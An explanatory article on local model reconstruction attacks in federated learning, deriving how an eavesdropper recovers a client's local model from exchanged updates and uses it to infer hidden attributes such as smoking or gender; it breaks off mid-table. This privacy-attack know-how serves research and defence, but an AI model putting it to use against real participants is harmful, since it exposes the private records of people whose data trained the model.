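# Reconstructing a Model from Part of Its Training Process

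## What is being reconstructed, and what the adversary sees

A machine-learning model consists of an architecture, which fixes the form of a calculation, and parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the calculation gives good answers. Model reconstruction means recovering parameters that one never received. The adversary works from what the training process released: messages between machines, sums of those messages, some of the model's layers, later versions of the model, or its outputs. Many of these situations arise in federated learning, where several organizations or devices train one model together while each keeps its own data.

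### One round of federated learning

Each participant, called a client, is a phone, hospital or airline with private records. A server coordinates them. Suppose client $c$ holds $S_c$ records, each with an input $x_i$ and a true value $y_i$, and let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the model's prediction for a record falls from the true value, and the client's loss is the average over its records:

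$$L_c(\theta) = \frac{1}{S_c}\sum_{i=1}^{S_c} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

Together the clients look for the parameters that minimize a weighted sum of these losses,

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) = \sum_c p_c\, L_c(\theta), \qquad \sum_c p_c = 1.$$

The weights $p_c$ set how much each client's errors count. In *Local Model Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning and their Uses*, Driouich, Neglia and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict ticket prices across ten European airlines, the smallest with 2,995 records and the largest with 19,287. Equal weights would give each airline 10 percent of the total, while weights proportional to size, the other common choice, would give the smallest about 3 percent and the largest about 20 percent.

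No single machine can compute $L$, because none holds all the records. The standard algorithm, FedAvg (short for federated averaging), approaches the minimum in rounds:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the current global model $\theta^t$.
2. Each client copies that model and splits its records into batches. For every batch it computes the average gradient $g$ of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way: $\theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c - \eta\, g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. One pass through all the records is an epoch, and a client may make several.
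3. The client sends the resulting model $\theta_c^t$ back.
4. The server averages the models it has received. The average is the next global model, $\theta^{t+1}$.

The main airline experiment uses batches of 512 records and one epoch, so the smallest airline takes 6 steps per round and the largest takes 38.

The server and client each send a full set of parameters, but never any training records. The two messages, $\theta^t$ from the server and $\theta_c^t$ from the client, make up one exchange, and the difference $\Delta_c = \theta_c^t - \theta^t$ is the client's update. This update is only sometimes a scaled gradient, though papers on privacy often treat it as a gradient. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) explains that a client that takes exactly one plain gradient step returns $\Delta_c = -\eta g$, so anyone who knows $\eta$ can recover the gradient $g$ by dividing by $-\eta$. After several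 steps, or with an optimizer that carries momentum between steps, the update is no longer a scaled gradient.

### Three models, one of them never sent

The global model is a compromise among all the clients. The last-returned model is what one client sent back in its latest round, a few steps away from that compromise. The local model is the one that fits a single client's data best, as if the client had trained alone:

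$$\theta_c^* = \arg\min_\theta L_c(\theta).$$

An adversary who reads every message still never sees $\theta_c^*$, because no client computes it. Operators deliberately keep clients away from it by limiting the number of local steps, since clients that drift toward their own optima slow the global model's convergence or prevent it.

Chuan Xu and Giovanni Neglia of Inria, the French national institute for computer science, introduced the idea of computing the local model anyway. They presented *What else is leaked when eavesdropping Federated Learning?* on November 19, 2021, at the *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning* workshop of ACM CCS, a computer-security conference. The abstract in the workshop program already uses the name "local model reconstruction attacks." The paper included a guarantee for linear regression, a heuristic for other models, and tests on logistic regression. The October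 2022 preprint by Driouich and colleagues extended the attack to neural networks and used the rebuilt model in further attacks. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2024) added an adversary who tampers with the training, and it appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025. The groups overlap heavily, so most of the evidence on this attack comes from one circle of researchers.

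Their interest in the local model comes from how closely it follows its client's records. Driouich and colleagues compared the models on the data that each client had trained on, averaged over all clients:

| Task | Measure | Global model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket prices | average percentage error (lower is better) | 16.4 | 10.7 |
| Income above $50,000 or not | accuracy, % | 74.4 | 90.5 |
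| Synthetic benchmark | accuracy, % | 77.0 | 89.9 |
| Recognizing faces | accuracy, % | 74.3 | 88.5 |

The last-returned model had an error of 16.9 percent on ticket prices, slightly higher than the global model's. A few steps per round evidently leave a client far from its own optimum.

Part of the gap is overfitting. A model trained only on one client's records can fit their random quirks, and as Diana and colleagues point out, it has the lowest training error but generally isn't the best model for new data. Part of the gap may also reflect real local patterns. In the airline data, the local model of a carrier selling business fares was 23 percent away from the global model, and that of a basic-economy carrier was 25 percent away, while seven of the other eight were within 8 percent. Averaging with other clients' models blurs both the quirks and the patterns, either of which can help an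 adversary learn what is in the client's records.

### What different adversaries hold

The server is the best-placed adversary because it receives every client's returned model. Encrypting the connection protects the models only from third parties on the network, since in ordinary FedAvg the server must decrypt them before it can average them.

A passive adversary, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol and reads the messages he can see. Driouich and colleagues assume that he knows the architecture, the loss function and the training algorithm, and that he sees one client's exchanges in some of the rounds, but not that client's local model. *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (2025) considers an outsider who intercepts what clients send to the server and uses it to estimate the model. The quality of the estimate depends partly on how likely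 the server is to select a given client.

An active adversary also alters messages, for instance by sending a client a forged model and studying the response. Diana and colleagues let the adversary change the model's parameters but not its architecture, because an altered architecture would be easy to notice. *ARES* (2026), an attack that extracts training data, works under the same restriction. Its threat model also includes anyone who obtains the server's state in a temporary breach, so the danger exists even if the server's operator is honest.

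A client can also be an adversary, but it sees less, since it receives the global models and knows only its own updates. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025), a client makes up for this by distorting its updates to draw out information about its peers' data.

Some arrangements also limit what the server sees. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates, so it lacks each client's individual update. *Federated Art Chase* shows that the server can still compute the clients' pooled gradient from the change in the global model alone if every participating client takes one plain step at the same learning rate. Other arrangements split the model by layer. In the setting of *MAUI* (2025), the server receives updates only for the classification head, the final part of a network that turns extracted features into a label. Similarly,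 a company that runs one block of layers in a joint training pipeline has that block but not the rest of the model.

An adversary who acts after training may have no access to the process. He may hold several fine-tuned versions of a base model (copies that someone trained further for particular tasks) and want the unreleased base. Or he may only be able to send inputs and read outputs. In *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) count the end users of a deployed service among the possible adversaries, and list making a replica among the things an outsider can do.

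### Exact, equivalent, or merely alike

Exact reconstruction means recovering the value of every parameter, up to rounding, and it is possible in some cases. For linear regression with full-batch steps, Driouich and colleagues prove that a passive adversary who observes enough exchanges can work out how a client responds to any model. The adversary can then find the one model the client would leave unchanged, which is the client's local model.

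For neural networks there is an obstacle that has nothing to do with secrecy: different parameters can define the same function. Take a tiny network with two hidden units,

$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\, x-1) + 5\max(0,\, 3x+4).$$

Writing the second term first changes the order of the parameters but not the outputs. A layer of 256 hidden units, the size used in the airline experiment, has 256! such orderings. Someone who sees only outputs cannot tell which ordering the owner's file uses, so he can at best recover the parameters up to this symmetry. For most purposes the result is as good as the original, although it would fail a naive parameter-by-parameter comparison.

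An adversary who reads federated exchanges has an advantage because the messages arrive with the hidden units already in order. But reordering the units of a best-fitting network gives another network that fits just as well, so many networks qualify as the local model, and researchers have to choose one as a reference. Diana and colleagues use the network obtained by running Adam, a widely used optimizer, for a very large number of iterations on the client's data.

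A weaker form of success is a reconstructed model that behaves like the original. Driouich and colleagues judge their neural-network reconstructions by this standard, using a score called Zest. Zest measures how closely simple explanations of the two models' predictions agree about which features of an input mattered. It can compare models with different architectures, so a high score is no evidence that any individual parameter is right. A reconstruction that scores high may be enough for an adversary who wants to query the model about a client's records, but not for one who wants the parameters themselves.

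### From a model to private records

By contrast, some attacks use gradients to learn about the training data rather than to rebuild a model. In gradient inversion, the adversary invents candidate records, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until that gradient matches the observed update. The server can do this by reading messages or, more aggressively, by crafting the global model, and *No More Guessing* (2026) distinguishes these two settings. Other attacks infer less than whole records. *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) trains a simple classifier on last-layer gradients from successive rounds to decide whether a record was in the training set, and adapts the method to infer hidden attributes.

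Each gradient blends many records, which makes any one of them harder to recover. Driouich and colleagues cite earlier tests on a face dataset in which the success rate of image recovery fell from 100 to 13 percent as the batch grew from 1 image to 16, and from 100 to 39 percent as the number of local steps rose from 1 to 9. Later methods can handle much larger batches, but according to *No More Guessing*, the quality of optimization-based attacks still drops sharply on ImageNet, a large photo collection, when batches exceed 256 images. Model reconstruction combines many exchanges instead of trying to separate the records in one. It produces a model, so the adversary needs a second step to learn anything about a person.

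*Sample reconstruction* needs the least outside knowledge. For each class, the adversary searches for the input to which the model assigns the highest probability of that class. The result is one typical input per class, which may not match any record in the file. In face recognition, each class is a person, so a typical input may be a recognizable face, but a typical input for a class such as "income above $50,000" would expose no one in particular.

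In *source inference*, the adversary has a complete record and tries to determine which client holds it. The adversary computes the loss of each client's model on the record and picks the client whose model has the smallest loss. If the clients are hospitals, the answer shows where a patient was treated.

*Attribute inference* fills in a hidden field of a record, such as whether a person smokes, when the adversary already knows the other fields and the target value, such as the person's medical charges. He tries each possible value and keeps the one that gives the model the smallest loss. For linear regression with a yes-or-no field, Diana and colleagues prove how the fit of the model limits his mistakes. Let $\theta_s$ be the amount that a "yes" adds to the prediction. The adversary subtracts the contribution of the known fields from the target, divides by $\theta_s$, and rounds to 0 or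 1. Rounding can fail only on records where the model's own error is at least half of $|\theta_s|$. If $E_c$ is the mean squared error, the squared errors sum to $E_c S_c$, which leaves room for at most $4E_cS_c/\theta_s^2$ such records. Hence

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{4E_c}{\theta_s^2}.$$

In an invented example, smoking adds $20,000 to predicted charges. If the model's typical (root-mean-square) error is $10,000, the bound guarantees the adversary nothing. It guarantees 75 percent accuracy if the error is $5,000, and 96 percent if it is $2,000. The local model has the smallest $E_c$ by definition, which is the formal reason the adversary wants it. But it may not have the largest $\theta_s$, so the bound favors the local model without proving that it always leaks most.

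Experiments with neural networks support the same conclusion for regression. When four clients trained on census data to predict income and the adversary guessed gender, Diana and colleagues found that the best passive gradient-based attack did no better than random guessing once the client held more than 256 records. An attack on the global model did at least as well as the gradient-based one at every dataset size, and having the local model added up to 30 percentage points. They are much less sure about classification. Gradient-based attacks did better in their preliminary tests, partly because an attack on a simple classifier can end up guessing from the label alone, so that it labels everyone with a high income a man. Driouich and colleagues had reported the opposite ranking on two classification datasets, and the disagreement is unresolved.

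## A linear model recovered exactly from one client's messages

An eavesdropper can exactly recover a linear model from a client that trains on all its records at once, because the client computes its reply to every model it receives by the same linear rule. The derivation below follows Driouich and colleagues. Like the original guarantee in *What else is leaked when eavesdropping Federated Learning?*, it holds for any number of local steps.

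### The rule behind a client's responses

Let the client hold $m$ records with $d$ features each, counting a constant feature equal to 1 if the model has an intercept. Put the inputs in a matrix $X$ with one row per record, and the true values in a vector $y$. The model predicts $X\theta$, and the loss is the mean squared error:

$$L_c(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\lVert X\theta - y\rVert^2.$$

The matrix $H = X^TX$ holds the sum of products for every pair of features. As long as no feature is a linear combination of the others, $H$ is invertible and the loss has a single minimum, the local model $\theta^*$. The gradient at any $\theta$ is $\frac{2}{m}H(\theta-\theta^*)$, so one full-batch step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

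$$\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta^* = \left(I - \tfrac{2\eta}{m}H\right)(\theta - \theta^*).$$

Each step multiplies the gap between the current model and the local model by the same matrix. If the client takes $K$ steps and the adversary subtracts the returned model from the received one, he gets

$$\theta^t - \theta_c^t = W\theta^t - v, \qquad W = I - \left(I - \tfrac{2\eta}{m}H\right)^K, \qquad v = W\theta^*.$$

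The attacker reads $\theta^t$ and $\theta_c^t$ from the messages. $W$ and $v$ are unknown to him but stay the same from round to round, so he can collect equations until he can solve for both. He can then compute $\theta^* = W^{-1}v$, the one model the client would send back unchanged.

In an example with a single parameter, the server sends 0 and the client returns 1.5. In a later round the server sends 2 and the client returns 2.5. The first exchange gives $0 - 1.5 = 0\cdot W - v$, so $v = 1.5$. The second gives $2 - 2.5 = 2W - 1.5$, so $W = 0.5$. The local model is $v/W = 1.5/0.5 = 3$, which appears in none of the four messages.

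Here $W = 0.5$, so the client covers half the distance to its optimum in each round. It might take one step, or two that each cover about 29 percent of the remaining distance. The adversary cannot tell how many steps the client took and does not need to know.

The last calculation requires $W$ to be invertible. Driouich and colleagues prove a lemma that it is, but they do not mention an exception. Suppose the learning rate is so large that, in some direction, each step moves the client's parameters exactly as far past the optimum as they had been short of it. An even number of steps then returns the parameters to their starting point in that direction, so the messages contain no information about it. This cannot happen if the learning rate is small enough for the client's own training to converge.

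### Why d + 1 exchanges are enough

The matrix $W$ has $d^2$ entries and $v$ has $d$, so there are $d(d+1)$ unknowns. Each exchange supplies $d$ equations, one per parameter, so $d+1$ exchanges supply as many equations as there are unknowns. With 11 parameters, the adversary needs 12 exchanges to find 132 numbers.

The equations must also be independent, which depends on which models the server sent. For one parameter, the two models must differ. For two parameters, the three models must not lie on a line, and for three parameters, the four models must not lie in a plane. Mathematicians say that such points are "in general position."

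Driouich and colleagues leave this condition out of their exact theorem, although training can violate it. For example, if $H$ is a multiple of the identity matrix for every client and all clients take part in every round, the global model moves in a straight line toward its final value, and the adversary learns no more about $W$ from a thousand rounds than from two.

The reconstruction takes little computation. Driouich and colleagues calculate that it takes on the order of $d^4$ operations, because they solve $d$ systems of equations (one for each row of $W$) with about $d^3$ operations each. But all $d$ systems have the same coefficients, the entries of the sent models, so a single elimination can solve them all and the total falls to about $d^3$. For a thousand parameters, that is roughly a billion operations, which a laptop can do in about a second.

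The adversary doesn't need to know the learning rate, the number of local steps or the number of records, because $W$ already accounts for all three. But they must stay fixed while he listens. If the client halves its learning rate midway, $W$ changes, and he cannot combine the exchanges from before and after in one system unless he knows the schedule. New records are worse for him because they also change $\theta^*$.

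The adversary can also learn about the client's records from $W$. If the client takes one step per round, $W$ is $\frac{2\eta}{m}H$. When the model has an intercept, the entry of $H$ that pairs the constant feature with itself is $m$, so the matching entry of $W$ is $2\eta$. This gives the adversary the learning rate, and dividing $W$ by $2\eta$ gives him $H/m$, whose row for the constant feature contains the average of every feature. If one feature marks smokers, he learns what share of the client's records belong to smokers before guessing about any individual.

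### Why order d exchanges are also necessary

A cleverer method could not get by with far fewer messages in every case. Driouich and colleagues show this by constructing a client whose data affect the messages one parameter at a time. Its matrix $H$ has 1 on the diagonal, $-\tfrac12$ in the positions next to the diagonal, and 0 everywhere else, a pattern called tridiagonal. Its vector $X^Ty$ is $(\tfrac12, 0, \ldots, 0)$. For three parameters,

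$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & 0\\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12\\ 0 & -\tfrac12 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta^* = \left(\tfrac34, \tfrac12, \tfrac14\right).$$

Every other client has a local model of zero. The server starts from the zero model, and each client takes one full-batch step per round.

When all parameters are zero, the special client's gradient is nonzero only in the first parameter, so only that parameter changes. In the next round, the $-\tfrac12$ entries beside the diagonal make the gradient nonzero in the second parameter, then in the third a round later, and so on. The other clients only pull parameters toward zero, so they never make a zero parameter nonzero. After $t$ rounds, the global model therefore has at most $t$ nonzero parameters. The best global model has no zero parameters, so training cannot reach it until the special client has taken part at least $d$ times.

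Showing that the adversary has to listen for about as long requires two clients that behave identically for many rounds but have different local models. Driouich and colleagues create the second client by replacing the last row and column of $H$ with zeros. The resulting matrix is singular, so this client has no unique local model and does not meet the conditions of the theorem that the example is meant to complement.

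Changing only the last diagonal entry of $H$, from 1 to 2, repairs the argument. The new matrix is invertible, and the changed entry multiplies only the last parameter of the received model. The two clients therefore send identical messages during the first $d$ exchanges, when that parameter is zero. With three parameters, the second client's local model is $(0.7, 0.4, 0.1)$ rather than $(0.75, 0.5, 0.25)$, but an eavesdropper cannot tell the two clients apart until the fourth exchange. In this example, $d+1$ exchanges are both necessary and sufficient.

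This requirement is a worst case, and an adversary who already knows something about the data may need less. It is easy to meet for a linear model with a few dozen parameters. It could not realistically be met for the airline network, which has more than 130,000 parameters but trains for only 1,000 rounds, so the attack on neural networks has to rely on a heuristic.

### When the client trains on batches

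Most clients train on batches, and the gradient of a batch differs from the full one by a random error. The errors build up over the round, and the adversary now observes

$$\theta^t - \theta_c^t = W\theta^t - v + \gamma^t,$$

where $\gamma^t$ is the accumulated noise. He can no longer solve the equations exactly, so he gathers more than $d+1$ exchanges and fits $W$ and $v$ by ordinary least squares, with the sent model as the explanatory variable and the difference between received and returned models as the response. His estimate of the local model is $\hat\theta = \hat W^{-1}\hat v$.

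Driouich and colleagues bound the error of this estimate. With $n$ exchanges and $K$ steps per round, they state that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\lVert\hat\theta - \theta^*\rVert \;\le\; \frac{2\eta\sigma d}{\lambda_{\min}(W)}\left(\lVert\theta^*\rVert + 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{K\left(d+1+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)}{n\,\lambda_0}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the scale of the gradient noise and $\lambda_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $W$, which measures how strongly the client responds in the direction where it responds least. The learning rate may be at most $m/(2\lambda_{\max}(H))$, so that no step overshoots the optimum. The theorem has four further assumptions:

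- No feature is a linear combination of the others, as in the exact case. Driouich and colleagues note that a pseudo-inverse can stand in for the inverse when this fails.
- The gradient noise is sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are about as rare as they would be under a normal distribution of comparable width.
- The models that the client receives are independent of the noise in its own earlier gradients.
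- The received models keep varying in every direction, so that the smallest eigenvalue of their averaged matrix of products (with a 1 appended to each model) never falls below some $\lambda_0 > 0$.

Quadrupling the number of exchanges halves the bound. When the learning rate $\eta$ is small, lowering it further does not protect the client. Although $\eta$ appears in the bound's numerator, $\lambda_{\min}(W)$ is then roughly $2\eta K\lambda_{\min}(H)/m$, so $\eta$ cancels. Lowering it reduces the noise and the signal in the client's messages in the same proportion.

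The informal version of the theorem requires more than $d$ exchanges, but the proof requires at least $d(d+1)$, or 132 for a model with 11 parameters. The proof uses a separate set of exchanges for each of the $d$ rows of $W$, and each set must determine $d+1$ unknowns. Driouich and colleagues separate the sets to make the errors in different rows independent, but the next step, which adds up the rows' probabilities of failure, doesn't require independence. The adversary can therefore use every exchange for every row, which reduces the factor $d$ in the bound to $\sqrt d$.

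The third assumption is the doubtful one, as Driouich and colleagues acknowledge. In each round, a client returns a model containing noise, the server averages that model into the next global model, and the client receives part of its own noise back. With equally weighted clients, that part is half if there are two clients and a thousandth if there are a thousand, so Driouich and colleagues restrict the result to large federations. The assumption would also hold if the adversary chose the models the client receives, but the adversary would then no longer be passive.

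Without independence, the stated bound no longer applies, but the adversary's regression can still work. It mainly requires the noise in each round to be unrelated to the model received in that round, and a client that draws fresh batches each time comes close to this. Standard results on time series then suggest that his estimate will be somewhat off after a few rounds and will improve as he observes more, provided the global model keeps changing.

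The fourth assumption also conflicts with the purpose of training. As the global model converges, the server sends nearly the same parameters each round, so the adversary learns little more about $W$ from late rounds.

### The regression run backwards

Diana and colleagues turn the equation around. Without noise, multiplying it by $W^{-1}$ gives

$$\theta^t = W^{-1}(\theta^t - \theta_c^t) + \theta^*.$$

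In this form the local model is the intercept. The adversary regresses the sent models on the differences and reads $\theta^*$ off the last row of the result, without having to estimate and invert $W$. For full-batch training, both regression directions recover $\theta^*$ exactly. For batches, Diana and colleagues give an error bound that shrinks to zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the earlier one does.

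That bound cannot be right as stated, because the noise is now in the explanatory variable. Noise there flattens a fitted line (errors-in-variables bias), and more data does not correct this. Here the flatter line gives the wrong value for the intercept, which the adversary is trying to recover.

The following calculation for one parameter is not in the paper. Let the sent models have mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and let the noise be independent of them with variance $\tau^2$. As the number of exchanges grows, the estimate settles at

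$$\mu + \rho\,(\theta^* - \mu), \qquad \rho = \frac{W^2s^2}{W^2s^2 + \tau^2}.$$

Since $\rho$ is less than 1 whenever there is noise, the estimate settles between the average sent model and the local model. The earlier client had $W = 0.5$ and a local model of 3. If the sent models have mean 1 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25, then $\rho = 0.25/(0.25+0.25) = 0.5$. The estimate settles at $1 + 0.5\times 2 = 2$, which differs from the local model by 1 however many rounds the adversary observes.

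The original direction doesn't have this problem with the same data. Its slope tends to 0.5 and its $v$ to 1.5, so the estimate tends to 3. The estimate's typical error is about 0.22 after 100 exchanges and about 0.02 after 10,000.

If the noise is normal, this example satisfies every assumption of the theorem, including the one on eigenvalues (the smallest is about 0.22). The proof wrongly applies a standard result for regressions whose noise is independent of the explanatory variables. A few paragraphs earlier, Diana and colleagues argue that the eigenvalue assumption is reasonable because gradient noise enters those variables and keeps them varied. In the AAAI version, they spell out the independence and eigenvalue conditions in the main text, but they keep the same algorithm and bound and do not address the bias.

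How much this matters depends on the batch size and on when the adversary listens. With large batches, $\tau^2$ is small and $\rho$ is close to 1. Near the end of training, the sent models barely vary, so $s^2$ is small and $\rho$ approaches 0. An adversary who listened only then would get something close to the global model and mistake it for the client's local model.

### Twelve messages out of 300 rounds

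Diana and colleagues tested the backward regression on artificial data. Two clients held 1,024 records each, with nine numerical features spread evenly between 0 and 1 and one yes-or-no feature that was "yes" half the time. The model had 11 parameters, including the intercept. The clients trained for 300 rounds, one epoch per round, with batches of 64, 256 or 1,024 records, so each round took 16, 4 or 1 steps. The adversary saw 12 exchanges, one every 20 rounds from the start to round 220. Over five runs for each batch size, larger batches brought the reconstructed model closer to the local model and made guesses of the yes-or-no feature more accurate.

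The trend is as expected, but it is weak evidence for the theorem. With exactly $d+1$ exchanges, the fit passes through every point, so regressing in either direction gives the same answer. The experiment therefore cannot show the bias that appears when the adversary adds more rounds. A client also gets back the largest share of its own noise in a federation of two, although the 20-round gaps leave time for training to remove some of it.

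Even with full batches, where the algebra gives an exact answer, the distance to the local model was close to zero but not zero. Diana and colleagues attribute this to ill-conditioning, which means the equations are nearly redundant and so magnify rounding errors. For example, suppose the server sends the one-parameter client 2 and later 2.001. The differences between received and returned models are $-0.5$ and $-0.4995$. If the adversary keeps three decimals, the second becomes either $-0.500$ or $-0.499$, and $W$ comes out as 0 or 1 instead of 0.5. He gets no answer if $W$ is 0, and a local model of 2.5 if $W$ is 1.

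The design of the artificial data probably makes the problem worse. Nine of the features have the same distribution, so $H$ acts the same way in many directions, apart from chance differences between records. In those directions the global model moves almost in a straight line, so 12 points from its path are barely in general position.

An adversary who has heard more exchanges than he needs can choose which ones to use. In experiments with linear models on real data, Diana and colleagues let him hear all 300 rounds, drew $10^7$ random sets of $d+1$ exchanges, and kept the set with the smallest condition number, a measure of how much a system of equations can magnify errors. The search is feasible because each set requires only a small matrix calculation.

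Searching for variety among the exchanges protects against rounding but not against batch noise. These clients used batches of 32, and noise alone makes the differences more varied and the equations better conditioned. The search may therefore favor exchanges in which the noise happened to be large, which would pull the estimate toward the sent models. Diana and colleagues report no distances between parameters for these experiments, so it is unclear whether this happened.

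### From the local model to a hidden attribute

They do report how accurately the adversary guessed one hidden yes-or-no field per record. The bound from the previous section, an accuracy of at least $1 - 4E_c/\theta_s^2$, depends heavily on the field's coefficient $\theta_s$. With a mean squared error $E_c$ of 0.01, the bound is 96 percent for a coefficient of 1, but for a coefficient of 0.2 it is $1 - 0.04/0.04 = 0$, which guarantees nothing. The artificial data include coefficients this small, because Diana and colleagues drew them from a standard normal distribution, which puts about one in six between $-0.2$ and $0.2$.

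The attack can succeed even when the bound is zero, because the bound assumes the worst possible arrangement of errors, in which each wrong guess comes from the smallest squared error that could cause it. A guess is wrong only when the error toward the wrong answer exceeds half the coefficient. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, half the coefficient is one standard deviation, so the adversary guesses wrong on 16 percent of the records and right on 84 percent.

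The bound holds for any linear model, the global one included. For the exact local model one can improve it. If the model has an intercept, its errors sum to zero among the "yes" records and also among the "no" records, because otherwise the client could lower its loss by shifting the intercept or $\theta_s$. The harmful errors in each group must then have others to balance them, and these use up part of the squared error too. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, turns this into

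$$\text{accuracy} \ge \frac{\theta_s^2}{\theta_s^2 + 4E_c}.$$

For the coefficient of 0.2 this guarantees 50 percent, which for an evenly split attribute is still no better than tossing a coin.

A fairly rough reconstruction of the local model can serve the adversary almost as well as an exact one. If the reconstruction differs from the local model by $u$, its mean squared error on the client's records is $E_c + u^T(H/m)\,u$. The extra term is quadratic in $u$, so halving the reconstruction error cuts that term to a quarter.

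In the experiments on real data, the adversary attacked one randomly chosen client and guessed gender from income records or smoking from medical charges. The table gives his accuracy in percent:

| What the adversary used | Income, Louisiana | Income, all regions | Medical charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 53.10 | 49.74 | 87.76 |
| Gradients, with the best rounds revealed to him | 58.19 | 55.97 | 94.68 |
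| Reconstructed local model | 59.05 | 56.56 | 94.13 |
| True local model | 59.10 | 56.56 | 94.13 |

Diana and colleagues take the match between the last two rows as evidence that the reconstruction works. The match shows that the reconstruction lost nothing that mattered for this attack, but the test is lenient because the adversary makes only one yes-or-no guess per record, and quite different parameters can lead to the same guesses. The Louisiana and medical clients also held random shares of a common dataset, so their local models should have been close to the global model, which the server hands out anyway. The comparison does not include an attack on the global model, so it is unclear how much the reconstruction added. A linear local model may also reveal little. In the income columns, the adversary guessed gender correctly for fewer than 60 percent of the records even with the true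 local model.

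## A neural network approximated from a tenth of the rounds

A client that trains a neural network does not respond linearly to the models it receives, so the adversary cannot find its local model by solving linear equations, but can try to learn the client's response from examples. In *What else is leaked when eavesdropping Federated Learning?*, Xu and Neglia tried this only on logistic regression, whose loss has no false minima. Driouich and colleagues applied it to networks with more than 130,000 parameters, with no guarantee that it would work.

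### Predict the update, then search for zero

The adversary begins with the exchanges he has read. Each gives him a model $\theta^t$ that the client received and the update $\Delta_c^t$ that it made. He trains a predictor $G$, with adjustable weights $w$, to output the update when given the received model:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \sum_t \lVert G(w, \theta^t) - \Delta_c^t \rVert^2.$$

He then freezes the weights and searches for the model with the smallest predicted update:

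$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \lVert G(\hat w, \theta) \rVert^2.$$

As in the linear case, he is looking for the model that the client would leave unchanged.

The one-parameter client of the previous section shows both steps. It received 0 and raised it by 1.5, then received 2 and raised it by 0.5. The line through these two points is $G(\theta) = 1.5 - 0.5\,\theta$, which reaches zero at 3, the local model. With more parameters the line becomes $v - W\theta$, and setting it to zero gives $\theta^* = W^{-1}v$. The exact attack on linear regression is therefore a special case of the heuristic, in which the predictor is linear. The squared length of the predicted update is then convex with a single minimum, so any sensible search finds it.

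That assurance does not hold for a neural network. Suppose a client with one parameter has the loss $(\theta^2-1)^2/4$, which has minima at $-1$ and $1$ and a local maximum at 0. One gradient step changes the parameter by $-\eta(\theta^3-\theta)$, which is zero at all three points, so a search for a zero update can end at the maximum. The adversary could reject that answer by checking whether the predicted updates nearby point toward it or away from it. The search can also stall where the predicted update is smaller than at nearby points but not zero. Training $G$ is another non-convex problem, because $G$ is itself a neural network.

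According to Driouich and colleagues, the quality of the result depends on how well $G$ imitates the client and how close the search comes to the true minimum. Imitating the client is hard because the local model usually lies away from the path that the global model follows, so the adversary must rely on $G$ in a region where he has no examples. A linear rule holds there too, but a network fitted to examples from elsewhere may be badly wrong.

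### Four tasks and 100 exchanges

The numbers below come from the preprint's revision of June 2023. Each of the four tasks has ten clients:

- *Flight Prices* is the airline data, with nine features such as origin, destination and time before departure.
- *Adult* contains 12,300 census records, and the network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. To make the clients differ, Driouich and colleagues gave the people with doctorates to three clients according to age and spread everyone else evenly over the other seven.
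- *Leaf Synthetic* is an artificial benchmark with 100 features and 2,000 records per client.
- *AT&T* consists of photographs of 40 people. Each client has every picture of four people and three or four pictures of each of the others.

The networks have three hidden layers of 256 units, or 32 for the faces, where each picture already supplies 5,600 inputs. Training lasts 1,000 rounds of one epoch each, in batches of 512 records (32 for the faces). The adversary reads every tenth exchange, or 100 in total.

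These conditions are fairly favorable to him because a client in Adult or Leaf Synthetic takes at most four steps per round, so little batch noise builds up. The three clients with doctorates each hold fewer than 512 records, so they take a single full-batch step and add no batch noise.

### What the similarity score measures

Driouich and colleagues use Zest, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2022, to compare each reconstruction with the client's local model. Zest builds on LIME, a method for explaining single predictions. LIME alters an input in many small ways, records how the model's output changes, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients show how strongly each feature pushed the prediction up or down. Zest collects these coefficients for both models and computes the cosine similarity between the two lists.

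Suppose that for one ticket, the first model's coefficients for two features are 3 and 4, and the second model's are 4 and 3. The cosine is $24/25$, or 96 percent. If the second model's coefficients were 6 and 8, the score would be 100 percent, although each feature would have twice as much effect in that model as in the first. Zest measures whether two models weigh the features in the same proportions, so two models with a perfect score can still make different predictions.

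The table gives the average similarity, in percent, to the clients' local models. In each cell, the first number is for networks without batch normalization and the second is for networks with it.

| Task | Global model | Last-returned model | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Prices | 71.4 / 61.5 | 70.7 / 63.3 | 84.2 / 79.1 |
| Adult | 70.7 / 63.2 | 68.6 / 61.5 | 88.4 / 83.4 |
| Leaf Synthetic | 67.3 / 60.7 | 65.3 / 60.1 | 78.2 / 74.5 |
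| AT&T | 52.8 / 50.2 | 55.2 / 51.6 | 57.3 / 55.9 |

The reconstruction ranks first in every row. On Flight Prices without batch normalization, its angle to the local model is 33 degrees, compared with about 44 for the global model. On the faces, its angle is less than two degrees smaller than that of the last-returned model.

A score of 84 percent is hard to judge because the comparison does not include a ceiling. Two networks trained on the same client's records from different random starting points would also score below 100 percent, and their score would show how much of the remaining gap is a failure of the attack.

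Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance in the current batch. The clients did not share those statistics, so the adversary lacked part of the model. This lowered the reconstruction's score by 1 to 5 points and the global model's by about 3 to 10, so the reconstruction's lead grew on all four tasks.

### How well the copy fits the client's records

A second comparison shows how well the reconstruction fits each client's own training records, alongside the earlier figures for the global and local models. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of the gap between the global and local models that the reconstruction closes. All figures are for networks without batch normalization.

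| Task | Global | Reconstruction | Local | Gap closed |
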